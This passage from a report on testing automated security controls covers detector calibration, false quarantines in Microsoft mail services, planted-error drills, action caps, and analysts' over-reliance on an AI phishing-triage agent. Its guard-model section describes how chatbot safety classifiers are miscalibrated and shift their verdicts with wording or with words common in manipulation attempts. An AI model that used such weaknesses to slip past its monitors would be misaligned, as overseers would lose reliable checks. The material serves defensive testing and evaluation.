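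F1 fell in every combination, by 0.81 to 1.61 points a month, despite the monthly updates. It fell much less or not at all on three older datasets, on which the researchers tested five of the methods with different training schedules. On one of these datasets, AndroZoo, F1 mostly rose. But confidence scores can become less useful even as F1 rises. With 50 new labels a month on AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month. Over the same period, the chance that it assigned lower confidence to a wrong verdict than to a correct one fell from 76% to 46%, slightly below the 50% that random scores would give.

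The results cover Android apps described by one type of feature, and the dataset leaves out apps with a single detection. A vendor's product could do better. The firm can use its own time-ordered records to run the same test on any control that reports a confidence with each verdict.

### Packed Windows files

Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code, which is then restored when the program runs. Malware authors use it to hide from scanners, and software companies use it to protect their products from copying. A packed file is therefore ambiguous to a control that examines files without running them.

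Yumlembam and colleagues trained a detector on EMBER, a 2018 predecessor of EMBER2024. On held-out files from the same collection, abstaining below a simple confidence threshold cut the detector's error rate from 0.48% to 0.03%, and it still decided 91% of the files.

They then tested it on 311,714 files from a collection that focuses on packing. The detector got 28% of them wrong. The researchers compared conformal rejection based on the detector's probability with their own version, which measures how uncertain ten separately trained neural networks are. These are the results for the version that accepted the fewest errors:

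| | Based on probability | Based on ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Files decided | 131,848 (42%) | 90,983 (29%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 20,037 | 14,157 |
| Error rate on decided files | 15.2% | 15.6% |
| Correct verdicts referred | 112,022 | 147,007 |

The reported improvement of about 30% is a fall in accepted errors from 20,037 to 14,157. But the new method also decides 31% fewer files, so its error rate on those files is no lower. A firm could have reduced accepted errors by referring more files under the old method. Testers would have to compare the two methods with each deciding the same share of files to find out which ranks errors better.

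The error rate for harmless files was much higher than the average. The detector labeled 84% of them malicious. After rejection, its verdicts on the remaining harmless files were wrong 69% of the time with the old method and 74% with the new one. Its verdicts on the malicious files it decided were almost always right. The detector treated packing as a sign of malware, often with high confidence. If each accepted "malicious" verdict had isolated a laptop, thousands of laptops would have been wrongly isolated even with abstention.

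A firm can run a similar test in an afternoon by packing a few hundred of its own harmless programs with common tools. It then compares the verdict on each packed program with the verdict on the original, and counts how many of the changed verdicts led to a referral.

### Guard models that are sure of themselves

The confidence scores of guard models, which screen a chatbot's requests and answers, are unreliable. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several widely used guard models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, and that even the better ones had average calibration errors above 10%.

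Newer models have the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured 13 guard models on seven public datasets. Average calibration errors ranged from 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, which they designed, to 25.77% for a small version of Granite Guardian. A model's error on one dataset was a poor predictor of its error on another. The same Granite Guardian model had an error of 3% on one set of chatbot answers and 65% on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. It wrongly flagged 72% of those requests.

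A guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can leave the operator with almost no useful way to adjust the decision threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of such a model's scores were almost exactly zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A model that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. If thousands of verdicts all have a confidence of one, an operator cannot use those scores to choose the 200 that most need review.

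High accuracy on the cases a model decides can also be misleading. *UniGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a guard model, one with extra training to improve its calibration. The version without this training scored well on the cases it decided, but only because it decided a few easy ones and would have deferred most cases. Testers should therefore never report selective risk without coverage.

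These studies mostly cover content such as violence and hate speech. A firm that uses a guard model to detect hidden instructions or leaked passwords has to measure calibration on its own cases.

### Rewordings and repeated runs

A verdict that changes when nothing relevant has changed is a sign of an unclear case, even if the control reports high confidence. Lek and colleagues found that some guard models changed their verdict when a phrase like "credit card details" moved to another place in the request. They also paired the same 250 safe answers with a safe request and then an unsafe one, and asked each model to judge only the answer. With the unsafe request, the share of answers labeled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The share barely changed for two models that use separate instructions for judging requests and answers.

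The number of suspicious words in a request can also affect whether a model flags it. Lek and colleagues used harmless requests containing words common in attempts to manipulate a chatbot. A Granite Guardian model flagged 2% of the requests with one such word and 11% of those with three.

The firm can test its mail filter in the same way. Testers take 100 emails and write five versions of each, changing the greeting, the order of the sentences or the signature. Two people confirm that the meaning is the same. If the filter uses a language model, testers also run each original five more times to measure how often its verdict changes without rewording. If the verdict changes at least once for 3 emails in the repeated runs and for 14 in the reworded versions, the wording probably affects about 11 of the 100.

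A filter that ignored the text would pass this test. Testers should therefore add small changes that do matter, such as a new bank account number in an otherwise identical invoice, and check that the filter detects them.

Some systems use disagreement between runs to decide when to abstain. Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, presents a malware analyst that runs the same language model several times on the same evidence, with some randomness in each run. It measures disagreement with entropy:

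H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs that reach verdict i. If five runs all agree, the entropy is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would refer only the three-to-two splits. Karbab reports that this kind of rejection raised accuracy on disguised malware by 4.2 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate by 4.0 points.

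Unanimous runs can still be wrong. The agent in the earlier example that closed the same six malicious alerts every time would have an entropy of 0 on each alert and would never refer any of them to a person. Testers should count these errors separately.

### How many referrals the analysts can handle

The firm has seven analysts who each spend eight hours a day on referrals. At 15 minutes a case, the team can review 224 cases a day.

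| Referrals a day | Hours needed | Cases waiting after ten working days |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 224 | 56 | 0 |
| 300 | 75 | 760 |
| 400 | 100 | 1,760 |

At 300 referrals a day, the backlog grows by 76 cases every day. After ten days, a new case waits more than three days for review if analysts work in order of arrival. The table assumes the same number of cases every day, but even at 200 a day, analysts have little spare capacity for a busy morning.

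Two hundred cases are 0.02% of the firm's million daily events, so the control has to decide the other 99.98% itself. If it referred just 0.1%, the analysts would need 250 hours a day. Staff time therefore limits referrals, so testers should read the risk–coverage curve at 99.98% coverage.

Most reviews will confirm the verdict the control would have reached on its own. On a normal day the control makes about 15 errors (10 false positives and 5 missed attacks). Even if it referred all of them, at least 185 of the 200 reviews would find no error. This is one reason to test separately whether analysts still notice the control's mistakes.

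To aim for 200 referrals a day, the firm can set the threshold at the 6,000th least certain score of the last 30 days. AURORA shows that such a target can be unreliable. Thirteen of its 16 combinations referred fewer apps than planned, and the gap widened over time for 12 of them. CADE, using its own probability, referred about twice the planned share on average. A worse problem was that in 31 of its 150 simulated months (five runs of 30 months each), CADE decided fewer than 20 apps and referred practically all the others.

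In another AURORA test, with only 50 new labels a month, the same combination referred between 33 and 2,216 apps a month against a target of 400. At 15 minutes per app, analysts would have planned for 100 hours a month but needed 554 in the worst month. A replay of the firm's own past year should therefore report the busiest day and week as well as the average.

While a case waits for review, the firm must choose between failing open and failing closed, as in an outage, and a long queue can make the wait last for days. An attacker could also fill the queue with unclear files. The firm can reserve some analyst time for cases that involve important machines and apply the backup rule to any case that has waited longer than, say, four hours. Testers can check this by sending 600 unclear cases in one morning and recording which ones a person reviewed, how long those cases waited, and what the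 control did with the rest.

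## Testing how wrong automated actions are noticed, limited and undone

The firm's analysts can review about 200 of its million daily events, so the control decides the rest by itself. On a normal day it wrongly isolates about 10 laptops. A bad model update or a blank reputation field could raise the false-positive rate from 0.001% to 0.1%. The control would then make about 1,000 wrong isolations a day:

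| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Wrong isolations a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

This kind of calculation goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which applied Bayes' theorem to security alarms:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × TPR / [P(attack) × TPR + P(harmless) × FPR]

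Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, that share falls to about 2%. The detection rate matters much less. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

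Axelsson expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. An automated control keeps acting no matter how many of its alarms are false, until somebody notices and stops it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring alarms, in which the system waits before responding. Waiting lets more evidence arrive but also gives a real intruder more time.

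### Wrong verdicts on legitimate mail and links

On 2 September 2026, Microsoft Defender for Office 365 began blocking links to Google Search in emails and Teams messages. The fault lasted about seven and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. BleepingComputer reported that pasting a link into a browser did not get around the block. Microsoft warned administrators that they might also receive alerts about the incident. It blamed an inaccurate classification and began reviewing how it rates web addresses. It is unclear from this explanation whether a machine-learning model made the mistake.

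Microsoft blamed a model for two incidents in April 2025 in Exchange Online, its hosted mail service. In both, the model marked legitimate messages as spam because they resembled messages from spam attacks. The first incident mainly affected mail with links to Adobe and lasted 50 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. The second affected mail from Gmail accounts from 25 April until 1 May, when Microsoft went back to the previous version of the model, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).

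In the forum post *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, an administrator described a filter that quarantined some emails for one recipient but let the same emails through to another. A tester who checked only one mailbox might have missed the fault.

Releasing a message does not undo everything people did while it was under suspicion. During the Adobe incident, TechRadar reported, users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files to ANY.RUN, a service that analyzes suspicious files and links. The files contained sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN traced the uploads to false alarms in another Microsoft product, Defender XDR. It made the analyses private to stop the leaks, but this could not remove any copies outsiders had already made.

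Stopping a wrong action may also take much less time than reversing it. On 5 February 2026, Exchange Online began quarantining legitimate mail as phishing, according to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026). By early on 12 February, the service was holding no new messages, but staff were still releasing old ones in batches, according to a copy of an interim notice in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026). They finished later that day, about seven and a half days after the incident began. In its preliminary explanation, Microsoft attributed the incident to a faulty rule for web addresses and did not mention a machine-learning model.

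An incident in August 2024 ended much sooner. Exchange Online quarantined some emails containing images for about four hours because they falsely matched a malware signature, according to Spam Resource's *Microsoft 365 was quarantining some image-containing emails (EX873252)* (2024). Microsoft said it had unblocked more than 99% of the affected emails and automatically resent them, as SC Magazine's *Microsoft resolves erroneous tagging of emails as malware* reports. This was not a machine-learning fault either, but a firm needs to be able to release mail in bulk whatever caused the wrong verdicts.

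A wave of false alarms can also hide an attack. When Microsoft's anti-spam system flagged safe links in September 2025, Cyber Security News (2025) told organizations not to treat the alerts as genuine threats. Testers can check how staff follow such advice by adding one malicious test link to a batch of false alarms.

### Planting wrong verdicts

Ordinary product tests reveal little about recovery from wrong verdicts. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), which tested two products that add to Microsoft's mail filtering, found no false positives for either. That is a good result, but it left no wrong verdicts to notice or reverse, so testers have to create some to test recovery.

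Testers insert a false verdict between the model and the software that acts on it. The target is something they know is harmless, such as an invoice in a test mailbox, a spare laptop or a test account. The rest of the control then behaves as it would after a real mistake. Testers record how long it takes anyone to notice, how many people or machines the error affects, how long it takes to restore them, and what damage remains.

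Here are invented results for the firm:

| Planted verdict | Who noticed | Time to notice | Time to restore | Damage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice is phishing | Nobody within 5 days | – | – | Late payment |
| Accounting program on 5 laptops is malware | An employee | 25 minutes | 3 hours | Unsaved work on 2 laptops |
| An employee's account is stolen | The employee | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | A scheduled report did not run |
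| Spare laptop is infected, Friday at 6 p.m. | An analyst, Monday at 9 a.m. | 63 hours | 5 minutes | None |

The quarantined invoice is the most worrying case, even though it involved only one message. Like the zero bot scores at Cloudflare, a wrong quarantine is a valid output, so it causes no error, and the recipient may not know the invoice exists.

For a fault that keeps producing wrong verdicts, the time to notice determines most of the harm:

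number affected = wrong actions per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

If a fault wrongly isolates 1,000 laptops a day, or about 42 an hour, and staff notice it after three hours and stop it half an hour later, it affects about 146 laptops. At ten minutes each, checking and releasing them takes an analyst about 24 hours of work. The firm should therefore test a bulk release as well as a single one. It should also measure recovery time up to the point when users can work again, because a console may show a laptop as released while it is still offline.

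Users need a way to report mistakes. In September 2025 Microsoft began letting Teams users in organizations with certain Defender products report messages they think were wrongly flagged as threats. In-app reporting won't work on a laptop that has been isolated from the network, so testers should check whether the employee knows whom to phone.

Appeals to the vendor also need to be rehearsed. In November 2026 a software developer posted *Official route to request Defender detection review* on Microsoft's forum. Microsoft's form required a sample of the detected program, but Defender had quarantined the samples, and the developer had not recorded their hashes (short codes that identify a file). The developer did not know whether the detection was wrong. A firm that rehearses an appeal with a harmless file will learn in advance what it must save.

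### Planting a missed attack

Nobody complains when a control wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, so the firm can't learn about these errors from complaints. To test whether they would be noticed, testers can run a known attack on a test laptop that can't reach other machines and force the control to close the alert. They then wait to see whether anything else finds the attack, such as a second detector, an analyst searching old logs, or a random recheck of closed alerts.

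Random rechecks rarely find a particular case. If analysts recheck 2% of closed alerts, they have a 2% chance of finding a single planted alert. If the attack raises ten alerts and the control closes all of them, the chance of finding at least one is 18%. Analysts would have to recheck almost 7% of closed alerts to raise that to 50%. Rechecks are more useful for estimating how often the control closes attack alerts than for stopping any one attack.

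### Testing each limit

Four limits can reduce the harm from a wrong verdict. Each needs a planted case, preferably in a laboratory copy first:

| Limit | Planted case | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 isolations an hour | False verdicts on 30 test laptops within ten minutes | The control isolates 20, holds the other 10 and calls an analyst |
| No automatic isolation of login or payroll servers | A false verdict on a copy of each server, including one with a new name | The server stays online and an analyst receives an urgent alert |
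| A person approves every deletion | A false verdict on a file while the approver does not answer | The file stays in quarantine |
| Isolation ends after four hours | A false verdict that the control has saved | The laptop returns to the network and stays there |

At 1,000 wrong isolations a day, the control reaches a cap of 20 an hour after about 29 minutes, or slightly sooner if correct isolations also count. If the control then stops until a person restarts it, about 20 laptops are offline, but if the count resets every hour, the control can still isolate 480 laptops a day. A slower fault that causes 15 wrong isolations an hour might never reach the cap but would affect 360 laptops a day, so the firm also needs a daily limit.

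The cap can also trip when nothing is wrong. If each flagged event is on a different laptop, the control isolates about 105 laptops on a normal day. That is only four or five an hour if they are spread over 24 hours, but an average of 13 an hour if they all happen during eight working hours. In that case, random variation alone would bring the total to 20 in at least one of those hours on about one working day in three. The firm should set the cap using its busiest normal hours.

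Some limits on automated actions allow more actions than their owners intended. If four management servers each keep their own count, a limit of 20 allows up to 80 actions. Restarting a server may also reset its count to zero. Testers can find both problems by spreading planted verdicts across all the servers and restarting one halfway through.

During a real mass attack, a cap helps the attacker. Suppose a worm infects 200 laptops in an hour at a steady pace, and the control recognizes 190 of them. It reaches the cap of 20 after about six minutes. If an analyst then needs 15 minutes to confirm the attack and lift the cap, about 48 more recognized infections stay connected. With a cap of 10, the same number would stay connected, but the delay would start about three minutes earlier, so the analyst's speed matters more than the exact cap. If nobody is there to lift the cap at night, 170 recognized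 infections would stay connected for the rest of the hour or longer, and they could infect other machines.

An attacker who knows the cap could use it up by putting suspicious but harmless files on 20 laptops before starting the real attack. The firm can reduce this risk by choosing a milder action for cases above the cap, such as stopping the suspicious program but leaving the laptop online. Testers should replay both a false-positive fault and a mass attack with the same settings, since a cap may work well in only one of them.

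Lists of protected systems go out of date, so the planted cases include a server with a new name. Suspicious activity on a protected system should always raise an alert, even if automated action is blocked, because these systems include login servers, which intruders particularly want to control.

After an isolation expires, the control can isolate the same laptop again if it still stores the wrong verdict. In the earlier reputation test, the control saved blank counts for 24 hours. With a four-hour limit on isolation, it could release a laptop and isolate it again five times, leaving the employee offline for most of a day. In a real attack, expiry might reconnect an infected laptop, so testers should also check that an analyst can extend the isolation.

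Security staff disagree about how much a control should do without approval. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organizations about language models. One analyst thought automated responses were too risky. Another thought acting late was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Wrongly suspending an employee's account as a test would show whether the firm's administrators restore it that quickly and what the employee could not do in the meantime.

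### Actions that repeat or stop halfway

An automated action can succeed without the control receiving confirmation. Suppose an isolation command works, but the laptop's reply never arrives. The control records a failure, so the laptop is missing from the list analysts use to release everything the control isolated that morning.

Repeating a command to isolate a laptop does no harm, because the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. But if the control repeats a password reset, the second reset cancels the password that the help desk has just given the employee.

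In November 2026, Xu (*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*) tested software that carries out actions proposed by a language model. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. Xu interrupted the software with ten types of fault and separately recorded what actually happened in the system that received the actions.

The most complete version recorded each action before sending it, gave it a fixed identifier so that the receiving system could recognize and ignore a repeat, and checked with that system after a crash to see whether the action had taken place. In 200 trials that involved a crash or a repeated request, this version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. The simpler versions repeated alerts and ticket updates but not status changes, because the receiving system checked a case's current status before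 changing it.

When Xu removed only the check that runs after a crash, no action ran twice, but in all 100 trials in which the software crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. Another version lacked the record of planned actions and some related functions. As with the missing laptop, it left an action in place with no final entry in its own log in all 170 trials that measured this.

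These safeguards slowed the software to about one-seventh of the simplest version's speed. That would hardly matter for isolations, since the software still completed three actions a second on the slower of Xu's two test machines. A more serious drawback was that the software left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu prevented it from saving its evidence. The trials reused 24 invented cases, and Xu built both the software and the receiving system. The results therefore show how these failures arise, but not how often they occur in commercial products.

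The firm can run a similar test in its laboratory. Testers stop the control's software just after a laptop isolates itself, restart the software, and check that the laptop appears once in the log and in the bulk release. They then start releasing 300 simulated laptops, interrupt the process after 150, and compare the control's list with the actual state of every laptop.

### Whether analysts overrule the control

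Human review limits wrong actions only if reviewers notice the errors. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested this for a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each classified 25 emails. One group of 56 could read the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without the agent. The other 59 received emails in the agent's order without knowing it.

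The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to add wrong verdicts. Each analyst's set included one attack labelled "harmless" and one harmless email labelled "malicious", both with plausible reasons for the verdict. The analysts who could read the verdicts knew that about 80% of the "malicious" ones and 95% of the "harmless" ones were correct.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's response | With the agent | Unaided |
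|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | Also calls it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless email, correctly cleared | Also calls it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless email, wrongly flagged | Also calls it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | Also calls it harmless | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack. When the agent wrongly flagged an email as malicious, 54% of analysts in one group and 48% in the other also called it malicious. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because this difference was not statistically significant. But each analyst judged only one such email, and the group sizes give a 95% interval of about −13 to +25 percentage points for the difference, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Even without over-reliance, human approval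 is a weak safeguard against false positives, because about half the analysts in each group made the same mistake.

The product closes emails it considers harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this practice because analysts usually agree with those verdicts and reviewing them takes time. Assuming that the agent caught 80% of attacks, analysts and agent together caught 70% under this practice, compared with 79% for unaided analysts. The difference was not statistically significant. The agent greatly increased the number of attacks that analysts found per minute, mainly because they had fewer harmless emails to review.

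Still, if these emails are closed automatically, nobody reviews the attacks the agent missed. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, including 120 attacks, and the agent catches 80% of the attacks with 80% precision. It clears 880 emails, of which 24 are attacks. At the rates in the trial, analysts reviewing all 880 would catch about 20 of the 24 if they did not know the agent's verdicts, but only about 13, or one for every 68 emails reviewed, if they did. A firm that cannot review all 880 could give analysts a random sample with the verdicts hidden.

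Experiments in other fields have also found over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images before and after receiving an AI estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed 29 wrong answers. The 7% is low partly because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure made the errors from wrong advice larger but not more frequent.

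The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. If the firm's console lets analysts confirm an isolation with one click but requires a written reason for a release, the extra step may encourage them to leave wrong isolations in place.

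*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews two ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation helps. Explanations can help if they make the answer easy to check, but they can also increase over-reliance.

### A trial with the firm's own analysts

The firm can measure over-reliance by mixing 80 test cases with known answers into its seven analysts' normal work over four weeks. In 20 cases the control has wrongly cleared an attack, in 20 it has wrongly flagged something harmless, and in 40 it is right. Every analyst reviews every case once, with the control's verdict visible in a random half. At 15 minutes a case, this takes each analyst about 20 hours. Here are invented results:

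| | Verdict visible | Verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared attacks that analysts caught | 38 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| False alarms that analysts rejected | 34 of 70 | 37 of 70 |
| Correct verdicts that analysts contradicted | 8 of 140 | 25 of 140 |

The last row is necessary because an analyst who disagreed with every verdict would catch every planted error. In this example, analysts who see the verdict miss more attacks but avoid many mistakes they would otherwise make. The firm might therefore hide the verdict only where a missed attack would do the most harm, such as in cases involving administrators' accounts.

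Planted errors have to be rare, or analysts will become more suspicious than usual. Here each analyst receives about two a day among more than 30 cases. Analysts should know that such tests take place but not which cases are planted, and they should not discuss cases with one another during the trial.

As the security practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues handed more work to language models, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks they might miss by relying on the models. Most preferred assistance to full automation in triage. One manager described a model that kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the company's schedule. These are opinions and recollections from people who volunteered to discuss the subject, and the researchers did not measure how often anyone accepted a wrong answer. However, the practitioners'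 main worry matches the clearest effect in Microsoft's trial, where analysts missed more attacks after the agent had cleared them.

Analysts' trust may also change with experience. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months with one company's security team and saw its members go from skepticism about language-model tools to regular use, but did not measure over-reliance. Analysts in Microsoft's trial were using the agent for the first time, so the firm should repeat its own trial after several months of normal use.

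## Presenting the evidence to the people who decide

The people who approve a security control rarely have time to read the test logs, but they have to decide what the control is allowed to do. At the firm with 10,000 laptops, they have four options.

| Decision | What the control may do | Results that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow automated action | Isolate laptops, suspend accounts and delete files without approval | Few wrong actions with or without faults, limits that work, and quick recovery |
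| Allow only reversible action | Isolate a laptop or quarantine a file, but delete nothing | Some wrong actions, which staff notice and undo in time |
| Advice only | Raise alerts for analysts | Useful verdicts, but too many wrong actions during faults, or slow recovery |
| Reject | Nothing | Too few correct verdicts to justify the analysts' time |

The recovery tests show which actions are really reversible. An "undo" button in the console does not prove that an action can be fully reversed. When testers planted a false verdict about the accounting program, staff got all five laptops back online, but two employees lost unsaved work.

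On a normal day, the costs favor automated action. The control flags 95 attacks and 10 harmless events. If each wrong isolation costs £200, isolating the 10 harmless events costs £2,000 a day. If the control only advises, analysts review all 105 cases at £10 each, which costs £1,050, and each attack continues until an analyst reaches it. Even if the analysts never make a mistake, automated action is cheaper once this delay adds more than £10 to the average cost of an attack.

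A fault can reverse the comparison between automated action and human review. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.1%, 1,000 wrong isolations a day cost £200,000. Reviewing the 1,095 flagged cases would cost about £11,000 but take the seven analysts five days. Automated action would be worthwhile only if that delay added almost £2,000 to the cost of each attack. But if a cap stops the control after 20 isolations, the wrong ones cost about £4,000 at most. The right decision therefore depends on how the control behaves during faults and whether its limits work.

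Limiting the control to advice also carries risks. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts were almost three times as likely to miss an attack if the agent had cleared it. Rejecting the control leaves the firm with its existing defenses, so testers should run the same attacks against them.

The firm can also combine the options. For example, it might let the control isolate office laptops but only raise alerts about payroll servers, and forbid it to delete anything.

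### A one-page record

Decision-makers need a short record of each high-priority test. This one covers blank replies from the reputation service.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Let the control isolate office laptops without approval |
| Claim | Missing reputation data does not cause wrong isolations |
| Conditions | Replay in the laboratory with the current model and threshold: 1,000 harmless installations, each of a different program, and 100 malicious programs |
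| Fault applied | A blank count in every reply |
| Expected behavior | The control records the count as unknown, flags no extra harmless programs, and raises an alarm within 5 minutes |
| Observed behavior | The control recorded zeros, flagged 30 harmless programs instead of 12, and raised no alarm. It missed 5 malicious programs, the same number as without the fault. It kept using the zeros for 24 hours after the repair. |
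| 95% interval | 9 to 27 extra false positives per 1,000 installations; 2.2% to 11.2% of malicious programs missed |
| Consequence | On a day with 2,000 installations, about 18 to 54 more employees lose the use of their laptops, at a cost of £3,600 to £10,800. Without a cap, one company-wide update could take all 10,000 laptops offline. |
| Not tested | Wrong counts that look normal; loss of the alarm at the same time; the engineering company's laptops |
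| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief operating officer, with name and date |
| What triggers a retest | A new model or threshold, a change to the reputation service, a confirmed drift alarm, or nine weeks since the newest test data |

Decision-makers need two figures for the consequence because the average applies only when employees install many different programs. The control will probably give a company-wide update the same verdict on every laptop. It flagged 3% of programs in the replay, so most updates would cause no trouble, but a flagged one could stop work across the whole firm.

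The claim failed, so the chief operating officer should not approve the request as it stands. The control cannot limit isolation to cases where reputation data is present, because it treats a blank as a zero. Until the vendor fixes this, a separate program could look up a well-known file every minute and switch the control to advice-only mode if the count comes back blank. Staff would also have to clear the saved zeros before allowing isolation again.

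The person who accepts the risk should be someone whose department would suffer the consequences. A security chief who chose the product has a reason to play down a few dozen lost laptops. Many companies keep a risk register, a list of risks with an owner for each. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains how to use such registers to bring risks in individual systems to senior leaders' attention. The firm could record the consequence, the owner and the retest date in its own register.

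### What an accuracy figure or a colored chart leaves out

The same replay can also produce a single accuracy figure. The control made 17 errors in 1,100 cases without the fault and 35 with it, so its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 96.8%. A manager who received only these figures would see a drop of less than two points and would not learn that false positives had more than doubled or that nobody had received an alarm. Averaging the fault-free run with the runs for the four faults in the next table gives 97.8%, which makes the blank replies even harder to notice.

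Red-amber-green charts show each type of fault separately but lose other information. Suppose the firm uses green for at most 20 harmless programs flagged and at most 10 malicious ones missed, amber for up to twice those numbers, and red for anything higher.

| Fault in the reputation service | Color | What the color leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Green | The control missed 9 malicious programs instead of 5 |
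| Delayed by 10 seconds | Green | Malicious programs ran for 10 seconds before the verdict |
| One week old | Amber | Nobody received an alarm |
| Blank count | Amber | Nobody received an alarm, and the zeros remained in use for a day |

Whoever sets the boundaries also decides the colors. If green allowed 30 false positives, the whole chart would be green.

Colors also hide the number of trials. No failures in 10 trials and no failures in 300 would both be green, although the first result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Untested faults are a bigger problem, since a chart that omits them looks complete. If the firm has tested 12 of its 105 combinations of dependency and fault, the chart should show the other 93 as gray cells. The chart then works well as an index, with each colored cell leading to a one-page record.

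### Assurance cases

Each one-page record covers a single test, but the decision depends on several tests together. An assurance case combines their results in a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with each claim tied to evidence. Engineers have long written similar documents, called safety cases, for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Suppose the firm's main claim is that the control can safely isolate office laptops without approval. The argument is that the harm from wrong isolations depends on how often they happen, how far one fault can spread, and how long each laptop stays offline. If all three stay within limits, so does the harm. Each part becomes a claim of its own (with invented results):

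| Claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A normal day brings at most 20 wrong isolations | Shadow mode averaged 10 a day over four weeks | The engineering company's 200 laptops could add another 10 |
| A fault isolates at most 20 laptops before a person decides whether to continue | Given 30 false verdicts, the control isolated 20 laptops and held the other 10 | When testers restarted a server halfway through, the count reset and the control isolated all 30 |
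| Staff restore a wrongly isolated laptop within four hours | Five laptops were back after 3 hours and 25 minutes | After a false verdict on a Friday evening, nobody noticed for 63 hours |

The firm has to respond to each piece of counter-evidence. It can repair the reset count and repeat the test, leave out the engineering company's laptops until they have had their own test, and either hire a weekend analyst or allow isolation only during working hours. If it chooses the cheaper option each time, the main claim narrows to "the control can safely isolate laptops at the existing offices during working hours". This is more useful than a pass or a fail because staff can use it to configure the control.

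A reviewer should also question the argument itself. None of the three claims covers missed attacks, so all three could be true even if the control missed most attacks. This case needs a fourth claim that covers them, or a main claim limited to wrong isolations. Confidence in the argument also falls as the number of claims grows. If each of three claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%.

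Critics object that people write assurance cases to persuade. The writers usually want approval, and they can stop looking for evidence once they have enough to support their case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had fatally undermined its safety case. An independent adviser had supported the safety case without checking it properly.

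Supporters of the method reply that an independent challenger and a written list of doubts can counter this bias. A useful challenger receives the raw results, reports to the person who accepts the risk, and earns the same fee whatever the conclusion. For each claim, the challenger asks whether the evidence is wrong, whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is right, and whether anything directly contradicts the claim. Each doubt goes on the list with an owner and stays there after someone answers it, so later readers can judge the answer.

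Appointing a challenger is not enough, because the Nimrod adviser was one too. The firm can test its reviewer, much as it tests its analysts, by altering one result in a practice case and seeing whether the reviewer objects. For example, it might change 300 different updates to one update installed 300 times. An assurance case also requires its writers to explain how they get from the tests to the decision, which readers would have to guess from a folder of test reports.

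### Who produces the evidence

| Producer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
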